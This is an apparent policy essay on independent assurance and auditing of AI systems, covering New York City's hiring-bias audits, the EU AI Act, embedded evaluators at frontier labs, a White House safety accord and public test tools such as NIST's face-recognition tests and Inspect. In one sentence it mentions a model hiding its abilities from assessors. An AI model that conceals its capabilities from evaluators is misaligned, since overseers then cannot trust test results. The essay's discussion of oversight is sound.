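In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a government-backed body, launched a pilot that paired 16 assurance providers with 17 organisations using generative AI. It published the findings that May. The foundation advised testers to choose risks that matter for the particular use, to expect that suitable test data will not already exist, and to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. It also advised caution when using one language model to grade another.

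This is sensible advice, and the pilot showed that outside testers could work on real products. But the participants were volunteers, and nobody compared their applications with similar ones that had no outside tester. The pilot therefore cannot show how many problems the organisations would have found by themselves, or whether users were safer afterwards.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed and tested a more detailed procedure in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). An assessor interviews people ranging from senior managers to those the AI system affects, and examines data, code and test results. The assessor rates both the process and its outcome at each stage on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives one of four overall grades. The lowest is for cases where the assessor had too little access to reach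 a judgement, which should make it harder for a client to hide a problem by withholding evidence.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which it no longer used. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four of the company's employees about the first and seven people about the second. Six experts then commented on the framework after a ten-minute presentation. The researchers report early evidence that the framework is usable and can identify problems specific to a system.

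Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is very preliminary. They applied their own method, revised it between the two cases, and found the experts through personal contacts and referrals. None of the 11 people they interviewed about the systems represented an affected community, although the framework calls for such people. This is a notable gap for a tool that helps decide who gets housing support. The researchers say that properly assessing effectiveness would require a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

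Research on auditing whole AI systems is at a similar stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits of how AI components work together and with their surroundings. Of these, 65.5% proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The review covers only this kind of audit, and its search ended in November 2024, so the figure does not describe everything assessors now do.

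The review also includes the case of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. An audit of the model alone would probably miss this risk, because the model had not malfunctioned. An assessor checking resilience would have needed to ask what Belo would do if its supplier cut it off.

### The dispute over health-AI laboratories

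Most hospitals cannot test every AI product they buy. In a 2023 article in *JAMA*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test products for them. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies, adopted the idea. A laboratory could test a product on records from several hospitals and publish the results, so each buyer would not have to repeat the work.

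Critics objected that a start-up might have to submit its product to a laboratory run by an institution that develops rival software or has a partnership with a large technology company. Republican members of Congress raised concerns about such conflicts of interest in 2024, and federal health officials in the Trump administration later distanced themselves from the coalition. Start-ups have a commercial interest in opposing the system, as do the large institutions in defending one that would let them judge other companies' products. Barring laboratories from assessing products that compete with their owners' would address the clearest conflicts.

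A national laboratory also can't replace local checks, as the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model showed. A good laboratory result would mainly help a hospital decide which products are worth testing on its own patients' records.

### When New York City required audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule known as Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

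impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's rule sets no minimum. An employer could publish the 0.7 ratio and keep using the tool, though it might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

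In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only when a tool's output largely determines or overrides the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether it does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report ignored the law or was exempt.

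*Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study led by Groves, helps explain the weak response. After industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool, most companies considered theirs exempt. The 16 experts and practitioners interviewed also described great difficulty getting data from employers and software makers, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The city's rules barred auditors who had helped build or use the tool, or who had a financial interest in the companies concerned, but required no particular qualifications.

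Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The New York rule created paying customers for auditors, which shows that a legal requirement can build a market. These studies did not measure whether the rule made hiring fairer. Employers with poor results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them, so the published audits may make the tools in use look better than they are.

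### Self-assessment in Europe and audits in Illinois

The EU AI Act covers many more uses but relies heavily on self-assessment. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including software that screens job applicants, the provider checks its own system and documentation against the Act and signs a declaration. For certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, the provider can choose self-assessment only if it fully applies recognised European standards. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. AI in a product that already needs outside certification goes through that product's usual procedure, as the X-ray model would.

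The same hiring tool could therefore need an outside audit in New York but only its maker's own assessment in Europe. Europe's rules are still broader, because the maker must also address data quality, human oversight and accuracy, while the New York audit covers only selection rates.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

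Illinois has gone further for the most capable models. A law signed in July is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives assessors time to hire and train staff. Europe's medical-device reform did not allow for the time this takes. New York's experience suggests that Illinois should also use the delay to settle who may audit and what access auditors get.

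### Assessors inside frontier companies

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that all frontier AI start at the first of their four assurance levels, which is based on a few weeks of limited access. They recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also proposed that findings expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example after a major change to a model. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the assessors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

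Access has since improved at two companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

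Access inside an AI company could give assessors much better evidence than a few weeks of testing through the public interface. They may be able to see how staff make safety decisions and learn about models that the company uses only internally. Companies have good reasons to redact some details, such as instructions for an attack that still works, but a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hid a security risk or something embarrassing. The assessor should at least state whether the redactions removed anything that affected the conclusion. Delaying the report can matter as much as redacting it if the company releases the model first.

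### Certifying AI agents for insurance

Certification is developing alongside insurance for businesses that buy AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a standard for agents, and arranges insurance against losses that agents cause. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over areas such as security. Testers repeat the technical tests on the agents every quarter.

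Insurance could give a certifier a reason to be strict, since careless certificates would lead to more claims. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer has a similar reason to care about plant inspections. But the incentive covers only losses the policy pays for. If an agent harms someone who has no claim, or causes damage far above the policy limit, the insurer doesn't bear the full cost. An insurer that also earns money from certificates might accept some extra claims in return for more customers.

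Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on an annual certificate. Still, if a company changed the model behind its agent the day after a test, customers could rely on outdated results for almost three months. Retesting after every major change would prevent most of this problem.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers a company should have under the accord: controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

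The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards that the auditors will be checking. That might be useful if auditors can comment on the drafts, but it could also let a company write its standards around what its auditor can test. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors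 to finish.

As of 6 December, none of the six companies appeared to have announced an auditor under the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI might argue that their embedded assessors already meet the commitment, but this would depend on whether the assessors examine the companies' controls as well as their models.

| Question | New York City's hiring rule | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The employer or the toolmaker | The developer |
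| Who pays? | Usually the employer or the toolmaker | Presumably the developer, which hires the auditor |
| Who sets the criteria? | The city specifies the calculations | The developers, which have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards |
| Who sees the report? | The public sees a summary | A committee of the developer's board |
| Who decides what follows? | The employer, within other discrimination laws | The developer, with its board committee overseeing the response |

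### Who counts as an independent assessor

Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise either by hiring a demanding assessor or by buying a narrow, favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if the rules required accreditation.

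The objection is still strong, because New York had a similar problem even with a legal definition of independence. Definitions do exist in the ISO/IEC vocabulary and the accountants' standards, but the accord adopts neither. Definitions also conflict. Groves and colleagues call an assessor second-party if it has a contract from the company it examines, and reserve "third-party" for one with no such contract. On that definition, an auditor hired under the accord would not be a third party.

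Competence is harder to define than independence. An accredited audit firm may know how to test whether staff follow a procedure but be unable to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, while a research group might have the opposite strengths. Requiring accreditation immediately could exclude some of the few organisations that understand frontier models, but leaving competence undefined lets each developer decide what counts as expertise.

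Assessors who propose rules for their own profession also have something to gain. Brundage and colleagues include staff of AIUC, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, the last three of which now have agreements with OpenAI. They bring practical knowledge to the proposals, but a public body should make the final rules. In the meantime, developers could name each assessor and publish its financial ties to them, the scope of its work and why it considers itself qualified. This would take little effort and would let outsiders spot the weakest appointments.

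### Whether assurance has reduced harm

The UK surveys count firms, revenue and opinions, the pilots test whether a method is workable, and the New York studies mostly measure compliance. None shows that assured AI systems caused less harm than similar systems without assurance. They also do not show how often assessors pass an unsafe system, or how often a negative report leads a company to delay or change a product.

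Comparing companies that buy assurance with those that don't would be misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to buy it. A fairer study would offer assurance to a randomly chosen half of a group of willing organisations, and to the rest a year later. It would need to be much larger than Singapore's pilot, which had 17 organisations. If 2% of systems normally caused a serious incident each year and assurance halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

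Researchers could use smaller groups if they counted problems that occur more often, such as wrong decisions that staff later correct. Insurers might be able to use larger samples to compare claims for certified and uncertified agents, provided they allowed for differences in how customers use the agents.

There are too few frontier developers for such statistics. Their auditors could instead keep a public record of each serious fault they find, whether the developer already knew about it, and what the developer changed in response. If years of audits produced hardly any entries, Illinois would have reason to ask whether the models were unusually safe or the auditors were missing faults.

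## The case for and against publicly owned assurance tools

Under the White House accord, each developer picks its own auditor, and auditors do not have to use the same tests. A government could supply some of the tools itself. A publicly owned assurance tool is test software, test data, a laboratory or a measurement method that a public body owns and maintains. The body can also employ the people who run the tests.

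| What could be public | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Gives tasks to a system, records its actions and scores them | Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Held-back test data | Lets testers use items the developer has never seen | Millions of photographs that the US standards agency, NIST, uses to test face recognition |
| Laboratories and computing | Provide controlled conditions for running a system | The computers on which NIST runs developers' software |
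| Measurement standards | Let different laboratories produce comparable results | An agreed rule for what counts as a missed crack |
| Staff | Design the tests, run them and interpret the results | Evaluators at the US government's AI testing centre |

A government can own any of these without owning the rest. For example, a health service could keep a secret set of chest X-rays and let private laboratories test models on them.

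Public ownership is different from open source. Anyone may read, copy and change open-source software. NIST's photographs belong to the government, but developers cannot see them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group rather than a public body, maintains a popular open-source program for testing language models. Dioptra is both publicly owned and open source. NIST released it free in July 2024 to help people measure how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

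Public funding is different from public ownership. A government that pays a company to build a test may not own any of it, and the company could later raise the test's price or stop maintaining it.

### The public-good argument

A good test is expensive to make and cheap to reuse. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 assessors each need a test for X-ray models. Building one costs $2 million, maintaining it costs $400,000 a year, and fitting a finished test to one assessor's equipment costs $50,000. Over five years, 20 separate tests would cost

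20 × ($2m + 5 × $0.4m) = $80m

One shared test would cost

$2m + 5 × $0.4m + 20 × $0.05m = $5m

Even if a public body spent three times as much as a company on building and maintenance, the total would be only $13 million. Sharing would still save money with as few as four assessors.

A private company could also build the test once and sell it to everyone, so this argument supports sharing but not necessarily public ownership. The company's price could exclude some users, though. If it charged $500,000, an assessor who could afford only $200,000 would go without, even though supplying that assessor would cost just $50,000. A public body could charge $50,000 or nothing. The cost argument for public ownership is therefore strongest when there are many small users, as in medicine, and weaker for frontier models, which only a few organisations can assess.

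Common tests also help buyers. If two makers measure their detection rates on different X-rays, a hospital can't tell which model is better. Regulators also need a way to check what developers tell them. The FAA had to rely on Boeing for information about MCAS, whereas nuclear regulators can often turn to technical support organisations. An AI regulator with its own tests could at least check a few of a developer's figures.

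Secret tests need to be held by an organisation that neither sells the systems under test nor depends on their makers. Leaked test items can have a large effect in face recognition, where developers commonly train on celebrity photographs from the web and then report results on smaller public collections. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports that having the same people in both collections inflates accuracy by an order of magnitude when a system must keep false matches very rare. A public body may also be able to hold material too sensitive to publish, such as visa photographs. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government agency NTIA, describes the need for publicly supplied test data as well established, because many organisations have no suitable data of their own.

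A few tests need classified knowledge. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that private companies would find it difficult, and in some areas impossible, to develop tests on a large scale with classified material. But they warn against exaggerating this need. Much of the work on biological risk requires no security clearance, since testers can measure how well a model helps someone troubleshoot ordinary laboratory methods.

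### Objections and replies

Public bodies can be slow. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a programme called AITE to test AI models on secret data from many fields. It hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, but it started with three and had results for one model. The first three involve [analysing images](https://ai-challenges.nist.gov/aite)

 in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers may replace their models several times before the programme reaches its planned size. The reply is that a test can stay current once the system behind it exists. NIST runs its face-recognition tests continuously, and a developer can submit new software every four months.

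Governments also struggle to hire people who understand advanced AI, because companies pay much more. A public institute that recruits them may take them from private assessors who are equally short of staff. Shared tools partly ease this problem, since 20 assessors sharing one good test need fewer test designers than 20 who each develop their own. A public body can also borrow specialists for a year or two, as INPO does, though it would have to manage their conflicts of interest.

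A free public tool could drive a private supplier out of business, even one with a better product. Thurnherr and colleagues say that one disadvantage of leaving the work to government institutes is that it doesn't encourage other suppliers. They also worry that an institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget shrinks. Governments can limit the damage by providing the basic parts that everyone needs and leaving companies to sell specialised tests and interpretation, but this would not help a company whose main product was one of those basic parts.

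An error in a shared test affects everyone who relies on it. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes a case at NIST, where the test set included unsuitable photographs, such as side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and pictures hanging on walls. Removing them in 2020 lowered the measured miss rate of every algorithm.

A small share of bad test items can distort comparisons between accurate systems. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 photographs show a tattoo or a T-shirt, and no system can match them. A system that actually misses 1 person in 1,000 will appear to miss about 6, and one that misses 2 will appear to miss about 7. The second system misses twice as many people, but their scores look similar. NIST announced its correction publicly, so readers could take account of it, whereas a private tester might have corrected its data quietly.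 A second test from a different source would still be a sensible precaution for important decisions.

Developers can train on an open test, deliberately or by accident. A public body can avoid this by publishing the software and keeping the test items secret. Developers could still tune their systems to the secret items by submitting repeatedly, but a limit of three submissions a year makes this much harder.

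### Political pressure on the US testing centre

Elected governments control public bodies and may want particular results. The US government's AI testing centre, a division of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 two former officials said anonymously that the centre's ties to the White House had grown closer, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, via ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

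According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

The centre was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

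Critics fear that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that a closer link to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Nobody appears to have shown that officials have altered a result, but outsiders have little chance of finding out while the centre publishes nothing.

Politicians have also openly directed some of the work. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March list tasks from a White House plan, including evaluating Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and removing references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's guidance on AI risk. Testing a model for political bias is reasonable, but testing only Chinese models can't show whether American ones are biased too.

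However, private assessors also face pressure from the clients who pay them, and laws can protect a public body. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its methods before testing and its results by a deadline, with narrow exceptions for security. These protections would help, but the centre does not seem to have them now.

Some tools would survive political interference better than others. If the British government closed its institute, other organisations could continue to develop Inspect from their own copies. But if the US government closed NIST's face-recognition programme, nobody outside NIST could continue testing with its secret photographs.

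### The face-recognition tests

NIST's face recognition tests, which began in 1999, have the longest record of any public tool for assessing something close to modern AI. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST runs the program on photographs that developers have never had for training or testing, then publishes the results under the developer's name. The 2021 report used six collections of photographs, including police mugshots, visa-style portraits and pictures from airport kiosks.

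The tests show that a program's accuracy depends heavily on how it is used. With good portraits, the best programs failed to rank the right person first among 12 million people in only about 0.1% of searches. That setting suits an investigator who checks a list of candidates. If nobody will check the results, the program must return only fairly strong matches. When Grother and colleagues allowed a false match in only 1 of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, the two best programs missed 3% to 5% of the people who were in it. With kiosk photographs, error rates often exceeded 20%.

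Few buyers could produce such figures themselves. Testers often want to see at least 30 errors before they trust an error rate, which takes about 30,000 searches if the miss rate is 0.1%. In a 2019 study of differences between demographic groups, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people.

Companies care about the results of NIST's face recognition tests. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that NIST had tested more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers. Vendors time product launches and sales campaigns around the rankings, according to the same outlet's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. In SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026), the French vendor Idemia advertises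 its first places. Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights* describes a 2024 US civil rights report, which recommended that organisations using face recognition with federal grants consult NIST's results or an equivalent.

The tests' effect on the technology itself is less certain. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) cites NIST's finding that search accuracy improved by a factor of 20 between 2014 and 2018. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) credits the tests with helping to raise accuracy and reduce differences between demographic groups, and recommends continuing them. But developers told NIST that the gains came from deep neural networks, which were transforming image recognition generally at the time. The tests probably helped by showing buyers which companies had improved, but there is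 no comparable industry without such tests against which to measure their effect.

Some differences between groups also remain. The National Academies report that rates of missed matches have been up to three times higher for women and for people of African descent than for white people, mainly when photographs are poor.

The programme has gaps that buyers could overlook. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) calls NIST's data the best available but notes that some vendors do not submit their software and that NIST does not test cloud services. Developers also submit prototypes, which may differ from the product a police force buys. Grother and colleagues found that one version of a developer's software could miss ten times as many people as another.

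Even the right version may perform differently in practice. The Policing Project, a research group that studies policing, considers NIST's tests insufficient for police use because officers and software work together. It recommends testing each force's system as officers use it. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* adds that the people in the test data must resemble those the police will scan.

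Public funding can influence tests and interrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, which uses face recognition at US borders, supports NIST's face recognition tests. This may help explain why they include so many border photographs, though such photographs are useful for testing border systems. The tests restarted in September 2025 after a pause of just over a month, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*, but a gap in government funding halted them completely in October. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that developers later returned and new ones were still joining in 2026.

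NIST's method, in which face-recognition companies hand over their programs for testing, would be harder to use on frontier models because developers would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable models. Running the test on the developer's servers instead could expose the questions, so the two sides would need either a secure computer that neither could copy from or an enforceable promise from the developer not to look at the questions.

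### Inspect, AI Verify and Moonshot

Britain and Singapore have concentrated on software that others can run for themselves.

| | NIST's face tests | Inspect | AI Verify and Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US government | UK government | Singapore's government, through a non-profit foundation |
| Main users | Developers who submit software and buyers who compare it | Governments, research groups and AI developers | Companies testing their own systems |
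| Maintenance | NIST staff | The AI Security Institute and outside programmers | The foundation and outside contributors |
| Results | Public, under each developer's name | The user decides whether to publish | The user decides whether to publish |
| Evidence of influence | Vendors advertise their rankings, and outside experts credit the tests with some improvement | Other assessors have adopted it | Companies have taken part in pilots |

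The UK institute released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them (including any tools the model may use), and a scoring method. The software records each attempt, so a second assessor can check whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool broke. Users can run the same test on models from several developers with few changes.

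Thurnherr and colleagues name Inspect as the kind of tool that public bodies should provide. METR, the evaluator with staff access at Anthropic, had built its own test platform but decided to move to Inspect. This is good evidence of Inspect's quality, since METR already had an alternative and understood what switching would involve. But it doesn't show that using Inspect has led anyone to change a product or stop a release. Running a poor test in Inspect also doesn't make the test valid.

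Singapore introduced AI Verify in 2022 and made it open source in 2023. It is meant mainly for models that classify things or predict numbers, such as a bank's model for approving loans. It combines technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with questions about how the company manages its AI. In 2024 Singapore added Moonshot, which provides standard benchmarks and red-teaming tools for language models.

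Both tools let a company test its own system without showing the model or data to anyone else. This makes them easy to start using, and a small company may find faults it would otherwise have missed. But the company chooses the tests and can withhold or ignore a bad report. AI Verify also sets no pass mark. There seems to be no published study of how often either tool led a company to change or withdraw a product.

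NIST's tests probably influence vendors more because buyers can see who did badly. Britain and Singapore could get some of the same effect while keeping their software open if they kept a set of test items secret, had independent staff run them, and published the scores of companies that want to advertise their results.

### Dividing the work between public and private bodies

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, offer a method for deciding who should build each test. The four options are a government institute alone, the institute with experts it hires, an outside group funded by the institute or an AI company, and the AI company itself.

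They first ask who is capable. This depends on the necessary skills, security clearances, access to the model and money. Among the capable candidates, they then ask who would be quickest, who is independent enough for the seriousness of the risk, and whether a public body could tell if the test was bad. Their examples lead to different answers:

| What the test measures | Who should build it | Main reasons |
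|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | A government institute | The work may need classified information and extensive access to the model |
| Whether a model makes public information more useful to someone building a biological weapon | Outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies under a legal duty | The work needs biologists but probably no secrets |
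| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, without access to its internals | The same | There are experts both inside and outside government |

The method treats different tests differently, but it leaves difficult judgements to its users. When a test is needed urgently, the choice favours whoever can work fastest, which may be the AI company with the greatest conflict of interest. In that case, a public body could accept the company's test for a limited time while paying someone else to build a replacement. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies negotiate access to models on behalf of outside assessors, who would then depend less on the developer's goodwill.

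The UK government is funding private tools as well as maintaining its own. It planned to open applications in spring 2026 for its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which is for new ways to find and address risks from highly capable AI. The fund equals about 1% of the assurance industry's estimated annual value, so it can support promising methods but not the whole market. The government would get more for its money if it required winners to publish how well their methods work, including failures. Otherwise, each assessor who buys a tool may have to repeat the trials.

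Britain's AI measurement centre, at the National Physical Laboratory, addresses a different weakness, which is that laboratories may get different results when they test the same system. As the national measurement institute, the laboratory has traditionally made sure that a kilogram or a volt means the same thing everywhere. An equivalent service for AI could send the same weld-inspection model and scans to several laboratories, compare the miss rates they measure and trace the reasons for any differences. Private assessors would still do the assessments. The centre is too new to have shown that this works for general-purpose models, whose qualities are much harder to define than a missed crack.

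*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in and assign an auditor to each audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to direct government testing, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Siegel Singh is also among the critics ABC News quotes on the White House's role at CAISSI.

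The clearinghouse would remove the developer's choice of auditor, which the White House accord leaves in place. Pooled fees worked in Gujarat as part of a package with random assignment and re-checks, so the clearinghouse should be able to repeat some of its auditors' tests. It could use NIST's secret data or the CAISSI staff to do this. Voluntary membership is a weakness, because the developers who most need a strict auditor have the most reason to stay out. Congress could make membership compulsory, or government departments could refuse to buy models from developers who had not joined.

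A federal clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure, because officials who decide which auditors to accredit could favour lenient ones or exclude an auditor who had embarrassed the administration. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run a pooled industry fund instead, with clear rules on who qualifies as an assessor. This would give the White House less influence over the auditors, but companies could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory fee set by law would protect against that threat, and having the non-profit assign the auditors would keep officials from making individual assignments.
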